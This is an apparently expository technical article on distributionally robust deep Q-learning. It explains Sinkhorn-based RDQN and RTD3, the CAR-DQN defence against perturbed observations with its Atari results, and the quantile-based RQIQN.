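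RFQI's loss is the smallest change to an existing deep Q-learning program that preserves a true total-variation target. It needs one more network and a new label, and it can use the transitions already in the buffer. It also needs a known lowest value, which may not be available in a task without a fail state. RPQ with a chi-square penalty does not need that value, and its dual network only has to learn the average value of the next state.

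## How does the method work with continuous states?

When states are continuous, such as positions, speeds or share prices, a small error in the simulator usually makes the next state slightly wrong. KL and chi-square sets cannot represent this error because they include only distributions over next states the simulator can already produce. Robust DQN (RDQN), from *Distributionally Robust Deep Q-Learning* (Lu, Sester and Zhang, 2025), is designed for continuous states and a finite number of actions. Its uncertainty set lets probability move to other states but limits how far. The paper's October 2026 revision changed how the algorithm samples next states and finds the dual variable.

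### Moving probability over a distance

Suppose a robot moves along a track one metre long, with a gap in the floor between 0 and 0.3 metres. After a certain action, the nominal model always puts the robot at 0.5 metres. Let the payoff of a next state $z$ be its reward plus its discounted value according to the frozen network:

$$F(z)=r(s,a,z)+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(z,a';\theta^-).$$

The payoff is 5 on solid floor and 0 in the gap. A KL or chi-square ball contains only the nominal model here, so its robust target is 5. A total-variation ball of radius 0.1 gives a target of 4.5, no matter how far away the gap is.

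The Wasserstein distance takes account of how far away the gap is. A transport plan $\pi$ specifies how much probability moves from each nominal next state $s'$ to each new next state $z$. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the average distance that probability travels under the cheapest plan:

$$W(p,q)=\min_{\pi\in\Pi(p,q)}\mathbb{E}_{(s',z)\sim\pi}\big[d(s',z)\big].$$

Here $\Pi(p,q)$ contains every plan that turns $p$ into $q$, and $d$ is the straight-line distance between states. A radius of 0.1 metres lets the adversary move all the probability 0.1 metres, or half of it 0.2 metres. The gap begins 0.2 metres from the robot, so in the worst case the adversary moves half the probability there and the mean payoff falls to 2.5. If the gap covered only the first 0.1 metres of the track, the adversary could move only a quarter of the probability into it, and the worst-case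 mean payoff would be 3.75.

This suits errors such as a wrong friction coefficient, which tend to shift the next state instead of sending the robot somewhere arbitrary. But the designer has to choose a sensible distance measure. If some coordinates of a state are in metres and others in radians, changing the units of one coordinate changes which errors the set allows.

The Wasserstein worst case also has a dual formula with one scalar, a price $\lambda$ per unit of distance:

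$$\min_{W(p,q)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_q[F]=\max_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p}\Big[\min_z\big\{F(z)+\lambda d(s',z)\big\}\Big]-\lambda\rho\Big\}.$$

Every $\lambda$ gives a lower bound. If a plan moves probability by at most $\rho$ on average, its mean payoff is at least the mean of $F(z)+\lambda d(s',z)$ minus $\lambda\rho$, and choosing the $z$ that minimises this sum for each $s'$ can only lower the bound. In the robot example, the best $\lambda$ is 25 per metre. Moving 0.2 metres into the gap then adds a penalty of 5, which equals the payoff lost, so the inner minimum is 5 and the bound is $5-25\times0.1=2.5$.

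Neufeld and Sester developed a convergent Q-learning algorithm for this kind of ball in *Robust Q-learning Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Uncertainty*. With finitely many states, a program can find the inner minimum by checking each state. With continuous states, it would have to minimise a neural network's output over the whole state space to compute each label. Wang, Gao and Xie (2021) note in *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* that this inner problem is usually tractable only under fairly strict conditions, which a general Q-network does not meet.

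### The Sinkhorn distance

Wang, Gao and Xie avoid the search by adding a second term to the distance. It requires a prior $\nu$, a distribution over next states that the designer chooses and the program can sample from. The Sinkhorn distance is

$$W_\delta(p,q)=\min_{\pi\in\Pi(p,q)}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[d(s',z)\big]+\delta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p\otimes\nu)\Big\}.$$

The plan $p\otimes\nu$ sends every nominal next state to an independent draw from the prior, regardless of distance. The KL term therefore penalises plans that concentrate probability on a few destinations or on destinations that are unlikely under the prior. The regularisation strength $\delta$ sets the size of this penalty, and $\delta=0$ recovers the Wasserstein distance.

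For a Sinkhorn ball of radius $\rho$, the robust target is

$$y_{\mathrm{rob}}=\max_{\lambda>0}\Big\{-\lambda\rho-\lambda\delta\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p}\Big[\log\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\nu}\Big[e^{-(F(z)+\lambda d(s',z))/(\lambda\delta)}\Big]\Big]\Big\}.$$

As before, the sum $F(z)+\lambda d(s',z)$ is the payoff at a possible next state $z$ plus the penalty for moving there from $s'$. The exponential gives most weight to states where this sum is low. Averaging over the prior, taking the logarithm and multiplying by $-\lambda\delta$ produces a "soft" minimum, which approaches the true minimum as $\delta$ shrinks. The program can estimate this soft minimum from random draws, without searching for the worst state. The outer expectation averages over nominal next states, $-\lambda\rho$ accounts for the distance the adversary may use, and maximizing over $\lambda$ gives the highest lower bound.

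### Some radii are too small

An ordinary Wasserstein ball of radius zero contains the nominal model. A Sinkhorn ball can be empty even at a positive radius, because the KL term uses up part of it. Wang, Gao and Xie prove that the ball contains at least one model exactly when

$$\bar\rho=\rho+\delta\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p}\Big[\log\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\nu}\big[e^{-d(s',z)/\delta}\big]\Big]\ge0.$$

The quantity $\bar\rho$ is the part of the radius left for the adversary. The Sinkhorn problem is equivalent to a two-stage KL problem. We first replace each nominal next state $s'$ with a distribution over nearby states $z$, with density proportional to $\nu(z)e^{-d(s',z)/\delta}$. The adversary may then change these distributions, as long as the average KL divergence from the original ones is at most $\bar\rho/\delta$. When $\bar\rho=0$, the adversary cannot change them.

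With a uniform prior over the robot's track, the results are:

| Regularisation strength $\delta$ | Smallest possible radius | Worst-case payoff at radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Wasserstein) | 0 | 2.50 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0009 | 2.52 |
| 0.01 | 0.039 | 3.38 |
| 0.03 | 0.084 | 4.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.162 | No model in the set |

At a fixed radius, stronger regularisation (a larger $\delta$) shrinks the set and makes the target less cautious, so anyone who raises $\delta$ has to raise the radius too. The smallest possible radius also grows with the number of uncertain dimensions, because a smaller share of the prior lies close to any given state. For $\delta=0.01$ and a next state at the centre of a five-dimensional unit cube, the smallest radius is about 0.17, compared with 0.039 in one dimension.

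The theory that supports RDQN also doesn't cover the robot example. Lu and colleagues assume that the nominal model belongs to its own ball. A deterministic simulator combined with a continuous prior violates this assumption, because the KL divergence of a point mass from a continuous distribution is infinite. The target can still be computed and still guards against the gap.

### RDQN step by step

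In the revised version, one update of the Q-network works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of transitions $(s,a,s')$ from the replay buffer, together with the last value of $\lambda$ found for each.
2. For each transition, draw $N$ candidate next states $z_1,\dots,z_N$ and compute a weight $w_j$ for each candidate.
3. Compute the reward and the target network's value at each candidate. Combine them into the payoff $F_j$, and compute the distance $d_j$ from the observed next state $s'$.
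4. Estimate the remaining radius, $\rho+\delta\log\big(\tfrac1N\sum_j w_je^{-d_j/\delta}\big)$, and leave the transition out of this update unless the result is positive.
5. Find the $\lambda$ that maximises

$$-\lambda\rho-\lambda\delta\log\Big(\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N w_j\,e^{-(F_j+\lambda d_j)/(\lambda\delta)}\Big),$$

and use the maximum as the robust target.

6. Take a gradient step that reduces the mean squared robust TD error over the remaining transitions, and store each $\lambda$ for next time.

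The first version of RDQN drew its candidates directly from the prior. This works badly when $\delta$ and the radius are small. In a stock-market application, Lu and colleagues use a radius of 0.002 and $\delta=0.00005$, measured in daily log returns (the logarithm of the ratio between one day's price and the previous day's). After a large fall in the market, the nearest of a few hundred draws might differ from the observed return by 0.01. This is five times the radius, so the program would wrongly treat the set as empty.

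The revised version draws candidates from a mixture of sampling distributions that depends on $s'$ and $\delta$, so it can place them near the observed state. The weights correct for the difference between this mixture and the prior. If the mixture produces states in some region ten times as often as the prior would, each candidate there gets a weight of 0.1. The weighted average therefore still estimates the expectation under the prior.

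The revision also replaces gradient ascent on $\lambda$, which Lu and colleagues called the most expensive part of the first version, with Newton steps. These divide the slope of the function by its curvature to decide how far to move. For a given $\lambda$, consider the distribution $q$ that gives candidate $j$ a probability proportional to $w_je^{-(F_j+\lambda d_j)/(\lambda\delta)}$. The slope is

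$$\mathbb{E}_q[d]+\delta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\nu)-\rho,$$

which is the cost of $q$ minus the radius. If $q$ costs too much, the price of distance is too low and the step raises $\lambda$. The curvature is $-\mathrm{Var}_q[F]/(\lambda^3\delta)$. It is never positive, so the function has no false local maxima.

Both formulas reuse the payoffs from step 3, so the Newton steps need no further evaluations of the network. The stored $\lambda$ is a good starting point because the best $\lambda$ changes only when the target network or the candidates change. When $\delta$ is small, the program has to subtract the largest exponent from all the exponents before exponentiating and add it back after taking the logarithm. Otherwise, a payoff of 0.1 with $\lambda=1$ and $\delta=0.00005$ gives an exponent of $-2{,}000$, and a computer rounds $e^{-2{,}000}$ to zero.

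### What RDQN needs beyond DQN

Ordinary DQN needs only the reward that the environment returned, but RDQN also needs rewards for transitions that never happened, so the reward function must be available as a formula or program that accepts any candidate state. Computing a reward for each candidate avoids RTD-DQN's error of reusing the recorded reward, provided the program also identifies which candidates end the episode. This is easy for a trading agent, since the portfolio's return can be calculated from the price change. If the reward comes from a sensor or a human rating, the designer would first have to fit a reward model, and its errors would enter every label.

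The extra computation comes mainly from evaluating the candidate next states. With a batch of 64 transitions and 200 candidates each, the target network evaluates 12,800 next states per update instead of 64. A GPU can process them in parallel, but they still take time and memory.

Drawing whole states at random would also produce many impossible ones. In the stock-market application, each state has 62 numbers: the last 60 daily returns of the S&P 500 index, the agent's current position and the time until the next trading day. Only the next return is uncertain, so Lu and colleagues put the Sinkhorn ball around the distribution of that return, and the adversary cannot change past returns. For each candidate return, the program shifts the 60-day window, adds the new return and recalculates the position. Because the distance compares only returns, no one has to decide how to weigh a difference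 in returns against a difference in the time until the next trading day.

### How the prior shapes the worst case

Lu and colleagues illustrate the role of $\delta$ in an environment with one action and states between 0 and 1. The nominal next state follows the Beta(2,2) distribution, which is dome-shaped and centred on 0.5. The prior is uniform and the radius is 0.5. The reward is 1 if the next state is no higher than the current state $x$, and 0 otherwise. The discount factor is almost zero, so the robust value of $x$ is the lowest probability, over all models in the ball, that the next state is at most $x$. Plotting this value against $x$ gives a worst-case cumulative distribution.

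With $\delta=10$, this distribution is close to the uniform prior. The KL term uses about 0.3 of the radius, and dividing the remaining 0.2 by 10 limits the adversary to a KL divergence of 0.02. At $x=0.5$, the adversary can reduce the probability of a next state at or below $x$ from 0.5 to about 0.4. As $\delta$ falls to 0.01, the worst case becomes much more concentrated. The radius of 0.5 is very large because it equals the average distance from a Beta(2,2) draw to the point 1. Without regularisation, the ball therefore contains a model that always leads to 1, and the probability of a next state at or below 0.5 drops to zero.

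Whether a smooth worst case is better depends on the application. Wang, Gao and Xie note that when the nominal distribution consists of $n$ recorded data points, the Wasserstein worst case puts all its probability on at most $n+1$ points, even if the real quantity varies continuously. The Sinkhorn worst case spreads over the same states as the prior. In RDQN, the probabilities $q$ from the last Newton step show which candidates the adversary favours for a given transition. Wang (2025), in *Iterative Sampling Methods for Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, considers this way of finding the worst-case distribution indirect, and proposes sampling algorithms that find it together with the robust decision. The distribution could, for example, supply scenarios for stress tests.

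A poor prior can remove the protection against model mismatch. Lu and colleagues repeat the illustration with a Beta(1,5) prior, which favours states near 0, although the harmful states are near 1. This prior gives states above 0.75 a probability of about 0.001, compared with 0.16 under the nominal model. Even for small $\delta$, the computed worst case does not approach the one in the earlier illustration.

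With exact expectations, a small enough $\delta$ should solve this problem. Wang, Gao and Xie show that the Sinkhorn dual approaches the Wasserstein dual as $\delta$ shrinks if the prior gives every interval between 0 and 1 some probability, as Beta(1,5) does. But a program uses a finite number of candidates. Suppose the prior's density in the robot's gap is 1,000 times lower than on the solid floor. For $\delta=0.01$ and radius 0.1, the exact worst-case payoff rises only from 3.38 to 3.73. But 100 draws from this prior miss the gap 96 per cent of the time, and the robust target is then 5, the same as the ordinary one.

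The computed "worst case" can even be better than the nominal model. Under Beta(2,2), the next state is at most 0.9 with probability 0.972. If all the candidates drawn from the Beta(1,5) prior are below 0.9, which is likely even with 1,000 of them, the program computes this probability as 1. At $x=0.9$ the robust value is then higher than the ordinary value. Comparing the robust and ordinary targets during training can detect this kind of failure and takes little computation.

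For the stock index, Lu and colleagues use a Student's t-distribution, which is bell-shaped but produces extreme values more often than the normal distribution. They match its mean and variance to the training data and limit daily price changes to between −95 and +95 per cent. Additional candidates cover the tails. The upper limit matters because the agent may bet against the index, and a full bet loses everything if the index doubles in a day. At the limit, this bet leaves about 5 per cent of the money, a log return of −3.0. With a limit of +99 per cent, it would leave 1 per cent, a log return of −4.6. The limit therefore partly determines how risky the agent estimates such bets to be, even though no one expects the index to come near it.

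### The bias from using one nominal next state

RDQN chooses a separate $\lambda$ for each observed next state, so its labels are too high on average, like other plug-in targets.

The error is much less damaging for Wasserstein and Sinkhorn balls than for KL or chi-square balls, because they still include other states when centered on one observed state. The one-sample target applies the same limit to every outcome, whereas the correct target limits only the average transport cost over all nominal outcomes, so the adversary can use more of the radius on the outcomes where it does most harm.

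Suppose the nominal model takes the robot to 0.5 or 0.9 metres with equal probability, and the Wasserstein radius is again 0.1. The adversary can use the whole radius to move all of the first outcome's probability into the gap, so the correct worst-case payoff is 2.5. If the limit of 0.1 instead applies to each outcome separately, half of the first outcome's probability and a sixth of the second's reach the gap. The two labels are then 2.5 and 4.17, with a mean of 3.33. On average, the one-sample target therefore deducts 1.67 from the nominal payoff of 5, a third less than the correct deduction of 2.5.

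Lu and colleagues estimated the bias for one trained stock-market agent. They chose seven states that the agent reached in the simulator, from quiet days to days after a move of more than 10 per cent, and drew 8,192 next returns for each. They compared the average one-sample target with the target that uses a single $\lambda$ for all the draws. For the prior, they used numerical integration instead of random candidates, so the difference measures only the effect of choosing $\lambda$ separately for each draw.

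| Position | Share of the robust deduction that the bias gives back |
|---|---|
| Fully invested in the index | 0.05 to 0.42% |
| Half invested | 0.14 to 4.1% |
| All cash | 0.02 to 26% |
| Full bet against the index | 2.2 to 16% |

The shape of the reward explains much of this pattern. Before trading costs, the reward for being fully invested is the index's log return, so a shift of a given size does the same harm wherever it starts, and almost the same $\lambda$ is best for every draw. The loss from betting against the index grows faster as the price rises, so the best $\lambda$ depends on the observed return. The percentages for cash are high mainly because the deduction is tiny. The reward for cash does not depend on the index, and the bias never exceeds 0.00003 per day.

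Lu and colleagues conclude that the one-sample target keeps almost all of the cautionary deduction at the actions the agent takes. This holds in the four states where the agent fully invests. In one other state the agent prefers cash, and the bias cancels 7.7 per cent of the deduction, although that is only about 0.000005 per day. In the remaining two states, the agent's preferred position was not tested. The estimates come from a single training run with one radius and one $\delta$, in a problem with one uncertain number. The robot example shows that the bias can be much larger when the payoff drops sharply.

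### Discarded transitions

The feasibility check in step 4 can introduce another bias. The Sinkhorn ball is non-empty if the remaining radius is non-negative on average over the nominal next states. RDQN checks the radius only at the observed next state, so it can discard a transition even when the ball contains many models. It tends to discard transitions whose next state lies far from most of the prior, and these are often the most unusual outcomes.

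If the unusual outcomes are bad, discarding them makes the agent less cautious. Suppose 95 per cent of transitions from a state-action pair have a label of 5 and the other 5 per cent have a label of 0. The correct mean is 4.75, but if the check removes all the zeros, the network learns 5. If the unusual outcomes are good, discarding them makes the learned value too low.

In the first version, Lu and colleagues preferred to adjust the settings until no transition failed the check. That is still the better remedy, because a larger radius, a smaller $\delta$ or a wider prior addresses the cause of the failures. No draw failed the check in their bias estimates. In a new application, the programmer should record how many transitions the algorithm discards and which actions they follow, because even a small share of all transitions could include most of the disasters that follow one risky action.

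### RTD3: the same target with continuous actions

RDQN finds the best next action by comparing the network's output for every action, which is impossible when an action is, for example, a division of money among five stocks. For these problems, Lu and colleagues add the same target to the actor-critic method TD3 (Twin Delayed Deep Deterministic policy gradient) and call the result RTD3. One network, the actor, proposes an action, and two others, the critics, estimate its Q-value. In RTD3, the target copy of the actor chooses an action at every candidate next state, and the smaller of the two target critics' estimates replaces $\max_{a'}Q(z,a';\theta^-)$ in the payoff. The candidates, weights, feasibility check and search for $\lambda$ are the same as in RDQN. The critics therefore estimate the worst-case value of the actor's current policy rather than the best possible one, and training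 gradually improves the actor using their estimates. RTD3 also rewards the actor for spreading money across stocks and adds exploration noise that changes slowly, since independent noise would cause expensive trading at every step. Lu and colleagues bound the errors of idealised versions of these updates, but do not claim that gradient training converges for either RDQN or RTD3.

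## What if the worst case is taken over something other than the dynamics?

Some losses called "robust" do not vary the transition model. They take the worst case over the agent's observations, the noise levels in different parts of the training data, or possible errors in the network's own return estimates. They share much of their mathematics, including Wasserstein balls and exponential weights, with losses that do vary the transition model, so a reader cannot tell from the formulas alone what kind of error a method guards against.

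### Attacks on what the agent sees

*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents CAR-DQN (consistent adversarial robust deep Q-network), which deals with false observations. When the true state is $s$, an attacker may show the agent any state $s_\nu$ within a distance $\epsilon$ of $s$. The agent chooses its action for $s_\nu$, but the environment continues from $s$ under the usual dynamics. An ordinary DQN that wins at Pong by 21 points to 0 loses by the same score when the attacker may change each pixel by one brightness level out of 256.

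This can happen even when the average error is low. Suppose the state is a position on a one-metre track, and the correct action is worth 10 everywhere while the other is worth 8. The network is exact except in 100 evenly spaced intervals, each a tenth of a millimetre wide, where it estimates the correct action's value as 7. Its average error for that action is 0.03, and it chooses the wrong action at 1 per cent of positions. But every position has one of these intervals within a centimetre, so a sensor error of one centimetre can produce the wrong action anywhere on the track. If the network's largest error were below 1, its estimates would be above 9 for the correct action and below 9 for the other at every position, so no sensor error could change the choice.

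Li and colleagues prove the general point with a similar construction. Their states run from −1 to 1, and the best action is to move right in states above 0 and left in states below 0. For any error measure that averages a finite power of the error, such as the absolute or squared error, they build a Q-function that is as accurate as desired by that measure and wrong at very few states, yet open to attack at every state. If the largest error is small, only the states close to 0 remain open to attack. The theorem shows that fragile Q-functions with a low average error exist, but it doesn't show that training will find one. In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) leave the question of how training arrives at them for future work.

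### From the Q-function to the Bellman error

Nobody knows $Q^*$ during training, so the program uses the Bellman error, the difference between the network's output and its Bellman update. The Bellman infinity-error is the largest absolute Bellman error over all state-action pairs. The largest error in the Q-function is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the Bellman infinity-error. At $\gamma=0.99$, a Bellman infinity-error of 0.01 means that no Q-value is off by more than 1. Li and colleagues prove that a small average Bellman error does not, in general, guarantee that the largest error in the Q-function is small.

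Deep Q-learning also weights errors by how often the agent visits each state and action, so the 2025 version of the theorem requires this frequency to stay above some positive number everywhere. Li and colleagues argue that occasional random actions ensure this. Random actions do lead the agent to try every action in the states it reaches, but they do not take it to every state. In an Atari game, almost all possible arrangements of pixels never appear on the screen, including the attacker's altered images. The guarantee therefore does not cover the images that matter most for an attack.

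### The consistency assumption

Without some restriction on the attacker, there may be no single policy that does best under attack from every state. Li and colleagues restore one with their consistency assumption, which requires all states within $\epsilon$ of $s$ to have the same best actions as $s$. They write the Bellman update under attack as

$$(\mathcal{T}_{car}Q)(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}\Big[\min_{s'_\nu\in B_\epsilon(s')}Q\big(s',\arg\max_{a'}Q(s'_\nu,a')\big)\Big],$$

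where $B_\epsilon(s')$ contains the states within $\epsilon$ of $s'$. The attacker picks the observation $s'_\nu$ that leads to the most harmful action, but the action's value is still its value in the true state $s'$. Under the consistency assumption, the best action for $s'_\nu$ is also the best for $s'$, so the attack costs an agent that knows $Q^*$ nothing. The ordinary optimal policy is then the best policy under attack as well. CAR-DQN can keep the ordinary target and put all its effort into fitting it more evenly.

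Taken literally, the assumption is very strong. In a connected state space, a chain of small steps joins any two states, so if the assumption holds at every state, the same actions are best everywhere. The assumption fails in the proof's example, because the best action changes at 0.

Li and colleagues reply that exceptions are rare, occupying a total volume of around $\epsilon^d$ in $d$ dimensions. Their appendix derives this only for a continuous $Q^*$ with ties between actions at finitely many points, but boundaries between actions are usually lines or surfaces. If the best action changes along a straight line across a floor one metre square, a sensor error of one centimetre affects a strip two centimetres wide. That is 2 per cent of the floor, whereas the $\epsilon^2$ estimate is about 0.01 per cent.

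The assumption is more plausible for Atari, where changing every pixel by one brightness level does not move the ball. The 2025 paper builds it into the definition of the attacker, who may show only states with the same best actions as the true state. This makes the theorem cleaner, but a real attacker does not have to obey this restriction.

### A loss that a program can compute

The exact Bellman infinity-error requires a search over every state and action. CAR-DQN reaches a usable loss in four steps.

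1. Start from the largest Bellman error weighted by visiting frequency, $\sup_{s,a}d(s,a)\,|\mathcal{T}Q(s,a)-Q(s,a)|$, where $\mathcal{T}$ is the ordinary Bellman update and $d$ the visiting frequency.
2. For each visited state, look for the largest error among its neighbours, and weight it by the frequency of the visited state. Li and colleagues treat this as equal to the first expression, but it can be larger, because it also counts errors at neighbours that the agent never visits. That is an advantage here.
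3. Replace the neighbour's Bellman update $\mathcal{T}Q(s_\nu,a)$ with $\mathcal{T}Q(s,a)$. The environment only ever moves from the true state, so no recorded transition starts from $s_\nu$.
4. Replace the search over all states and actions with a weighted sum over a batch from the replay buffer.

The resulting loss is

$$L(\theta)=\sum_i\alpha_i f_i,\qquad f_i=\max_{s_\nu\in B_\epsilon(s_i)}\big|y_i-Q(s_\nu,a_i;\theta)\big|,\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{e^{f_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{f_j/\lambda}},$$

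where $y_i$ is the ordinary target for the $i$th transition. In practice, a Huber loss replaces the absolute value.

The third step is safe only if the Bellman update changes little between neighbouring states. Li and colleagues bound the resulting error by a constant times $\epsilon$ for "smooth" environments, in which a small change of state causes small changes in the reward and the next-state probabilities. Deterministic environments generally aren't smooth in this sense, because if two neighbouring states lead to different next states, their transition distributions have no outcome in common, however close those next states are. The bound is therefore uninformative for Cart-Pole or a deterministic video game, although the substitution may still work well there.

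The weights in the fourth step come from a worst case over the batch. An adversary chooses them to maximize the weighted error minus a penalty, which is $\lambda$ times the KL divergence between its weights and equal ones. The solution is exponential tilting, as in the KL dual, but applied to transitions instead of next states. Suppose three transitions have $f_i$ of 0.1, 0.5 and 2. With $\lambda=1$ their weights are 0.11, 0.16 and 0.73, and the weighted loss is 1.55, between the average of 0.87 and the maximum of 2. A very large $\lambda$ gives nearly equal weights, and as $\lambda$ approaches zero all the weight moves to the worst transition.

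The program still has to find the maximum over neighbours. It can use projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the image in small steps that increase the error and keeps every pixel within the allowed range. PGD may miss the worst image, so it gives a lower bound on the maximum. Alternatively, the program can use interval bound propagation, which gives an upper bound, often a loose one. This method passes an upper and a lower limit for every pixel through the network to obtain limits on the Q-value. If the target is 5, the prediction for the original image is 4.8 and the limits are 4.1 and 5.3, the error term is 0.9, the distance from the target to the farther limit, instead of 0.2.

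### The Atari experiments

Li and colleagues tested CAR-DQN on Pong, Freeway, BankHeist and RoadRunner, using 84-by-84-pixel greyscale images. They compared it with three earlier methods for resisting altered images. SA-DQN adds a penalty when an altered image changes the agent's preferences among actions. RADIAL-DQN computes bounds on each action's Q-value under attack and penalises overlap between the chosen action's range and the other actions' ranges. WocaR-DQN estimates the worst-case value under attack and combines it with the ordinary target.

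All the robust agents started from the same DQN, which had been trained for 6 million steps, and were then trained for another 4.5 million. During these extra steps, the allowed pixel change grew from 0 to 1/255 of the brightness range. The table gives the average score over 50 episodes without an attack, followed by the score under a ten-step PGD attack of size 1/255. The robust agents in the table were trained using bounds on the network's output, not PGD.

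| Agent | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 21.0 / −21.0 | 33.9 / 0.0 | 1,317 / 22 | 41,492 / 0 |
| SA-DQN | 21.0 / 21.0 | 30.0 / 30.0 | 1,236 / 1,232 | 46,372 / 44,960 |
| RADIAL-DQN | 21.0 / 21.0 | 33.1 / 33.3 | 1,342 / 1,342 | 46,224 / 45,990 |
| WocaR-DQN | 21.0 / 21.0 | 30.8 / 31.0 | 1,315 / 1,312 | 43,686 / 45,636 |
| CAR-DQN | 21.0 / 21.0 | 33.2 / 33.2 | 1,350 / 1,348 | 49,398 / 49,456 |

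Under attack, all the robust agents score far higher than ordinary DQN. Their scores are close to one another except on RoadRunner, where CAR-DQN leads RADIAL-DQN by about 3,500 points under PGD. Under MinBest, an attack that lowers the probability of the agent's preferred action, the lead shrinks to about 1,400, with a standard error of about 1,100 on each score. These standard errors reflect variation between episodes, not between training runs.

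On RoadRunner, CAR-DQN loses its advantage when attacks are larger than those in training. Under PGD attacks of 3/255, CAR-DQN scores 28,588 and RADIAL-DQN scores 42,162. At 5/255, the scores are 15,592 and 23,248. When both agents were trained with attacks of 5/255, CAR-DQN scored higher at that size (39,235 against 34,826) and also without an attack. On Pong and BankHeist, CAR-DQN had the best MinBest scores at 5/255 even though it was trained at 1/255.

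A high score under two particular attacks is weaker evidence than a proof that no attack can succeed. Li and colleagues also measured the share of RoadRunner frames in which bounds on the network's output prove that no change of 1/255 can alter the action. The share was 76 per cent for CAR-DQN and 99 per cent for RADIAL-DQN. In a separate comparison, a CAR-DQN agent also with $\lambda=1$ reached 95 per cent, so the share seems to vary considerably between runs.

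In that separate comparison, most of the protection came from taking the maximum over nearby images. RoadRunner agents trained on the average absolute or squared Bellman error scored 0 under attack, while CAR-DQN scored 48,230. CAR-DQN still scored 36,760 with equal weights across the batch, which left only the search over nearby images. On the other three games, equal weights lowered the attacked score by at most 7 per cent. Emphasising the worst transitions helps in moderation, but using only the worst one in each batch, which is closest to the infinity-error in the theory, reduced the RoadRunner score to 24,540.

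### Does any of this help when the dynamics change?

CAR-DQN protects against perturbed observations. The Atari experiments change only the images, and the 2025 paper's tests on simulated walking robots also change only what the agent observes. Neither set of experiments provides direct evidence about changed dynamics, so that question has to be settled from the loss itself.

CAR-DQN uses the ordinary target $y_i$, so with perfect training it learns the nominal model's $Q^*$. In the three-state example, action 1 reaches the good state with probability 0.52 in the simulator and 0.48 in the real environment. A Q-function with zero Bellman infinity-error in the simulator still takes the wrong action every time in the real environment.

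Resistance to false observations also doesn't imply resistance to real changes of state. Suppose the agent reaches a next state where its two actions are worth 10 and 8, and a nearby state has actions worth 4 and 3. The first action is best in both, so the consistency assumption holds. If an attacker shows the agent the nearby state, the agent still takes the first action, which is still worth 10. But if a change in the dynamics moves the agent to the nearby state, that action is worth only 4. With a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the target is 10 under the false observation and should be 4.6 under the changed dynamics.

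Reducing a network's largest error could also help indirectly when the dynamics change. Changed dynamics often lead an agent to states it rarely saw in training, where an ordinary network may be badly wrong even about the nominal model. However, CAR-DQN controls errors only within $\epsilon$ of recorded states, so it doesn't help if a longer pole takes Cart-Pole further from them than that.

The loss can also do harm where small differences of state matter. In the earlier example, the robot's track has a gap below 0.3 metres, and the payoff is 5 on solid floor and 0 in the gap. If the buffer contains the positions 0.31 and 0.29, labelled with those payoffs, and $\epsilon$ is 0.02, then position 0.30 is within $\epsilon$ of both, so the loss trains the network to predict both 5 and 0 there. Whatever the network predicts, one of the two errors is at least 2.5. It can reduce the larger error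 only by blurring the edge of the gap, and a cautious robot needs to know where that edge is.

### Predicting the spread of returns

Distributional Q-learning predicts the whole distribution of an action's discounted return, whereas ordinary Q-learning predicts only its mean. Implicit quantile networks (IQN), an established version, take a fraction $\tau$ between 0 and 1 as an extra input and output the return $Z_\tau(s,a)$ that the agent falls below with probability $\tau$. For example, $Z_{0.1}(s,a)$ is a poor return, and only one attempt in ten does worse. Averaging $Z_\tau(s,a)$ over all $\tau$ gives the ordinary Q-value.

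For every pair of sampled fractions $\tau_i$ and $\tau'_j$, IQN computes a TD error

$$\delta_{ij}=r+\gamma Z_{\tau'_j}(s',a^*)-Z_{\tau_i}(s,a),$$

where $a^*$ is the best next action on average. It then applies the check loss, which multiplies a positive error by $\tau_i$ and the size of a negative one by $1-\tau_i$. At $\tau_i=0.1$, predicting too high costs nine times as much as predicting too low by the same amount, which pushes the prediction down to the 10 per cent quantile. Most implementations smooth this loss near zero, as the Huber loss does.

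An agent can use the quantiles cautiously, for instance by choosing the action with the best average over its worst tenth of outcomes. But the spread between quantiles comes from chance events in the nominal model. If the simulator and the policy contain no randomness, all the quantiles should coincide, and the cautious agent behaves like an ordinary one however inaccurate the simulator is.

### RQIQN: a worst case over estimated returns

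Quantile methods have their own estimation problem. A finite set of quantiles for the next state does not contain enough information to compute the exact quantiles for the current one, so errors accumulate over repeated updates and the estimated distribution can shrink towards its mean. *Quantile Geometry Regularization for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes RQIQN (robust quantile-based implicit quantile network) to counteract this.

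Its worst case ranges over distributions of the target return. For one transition, the frozen network produces a finite set of values $r+\gamma Z_{\tau'_j}(s',a^*)$. The uncertainty set contains every distribution within a Wasserstein distance $\epsilon$ of those values, and the adversary picks the one that makes the check loss as large as possible. The recorded next state stays where it is. The best response is to shift each quantile by a fixed amount $\Delta(\tau_i)$, so the error inside the check loss becomes

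$$r+\gamma Z_{\tau'_j}(s',a^*)+\Delta(\tau_i)-Z_{\tau_i}(s,a).$$

The shift depends on how the Wasserstein distance measures movement. If it uses the largest distance that any probability moves, $\Delta(\tau)=\epsilon(2\tau-1)$. If it uses the root mean square distance (order 2), the general formula simplifies to

$$\Delta(\tau)=\frac{\epsilon\,(2\tau-1)}{2\sqrt{\tau(1-\tau)}}.$$

Both versions lower the quantiles below the median, raise those above it and leave the mean unchanged. An adversary designed to reduce the agent's return would lower the mean, but this one is designed only to make the quantiles hard to fit. The shift is the same for every state and action, so in a single update it cannot change which action has the best mean or the best average over its lowest tenth of outcomes. Any improvement must come from its effect on learning over many updates.

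The order-2 shift grows without limit as $\tau$ approaches 0 or 1, so Zhang and colleagues replace it with a bounded term,

$$\Delta(\tau)=\frac{\epsilon\,(1-2\tau)}{2\sqrt{\tau^2+(1-\tau)^2}}.$$

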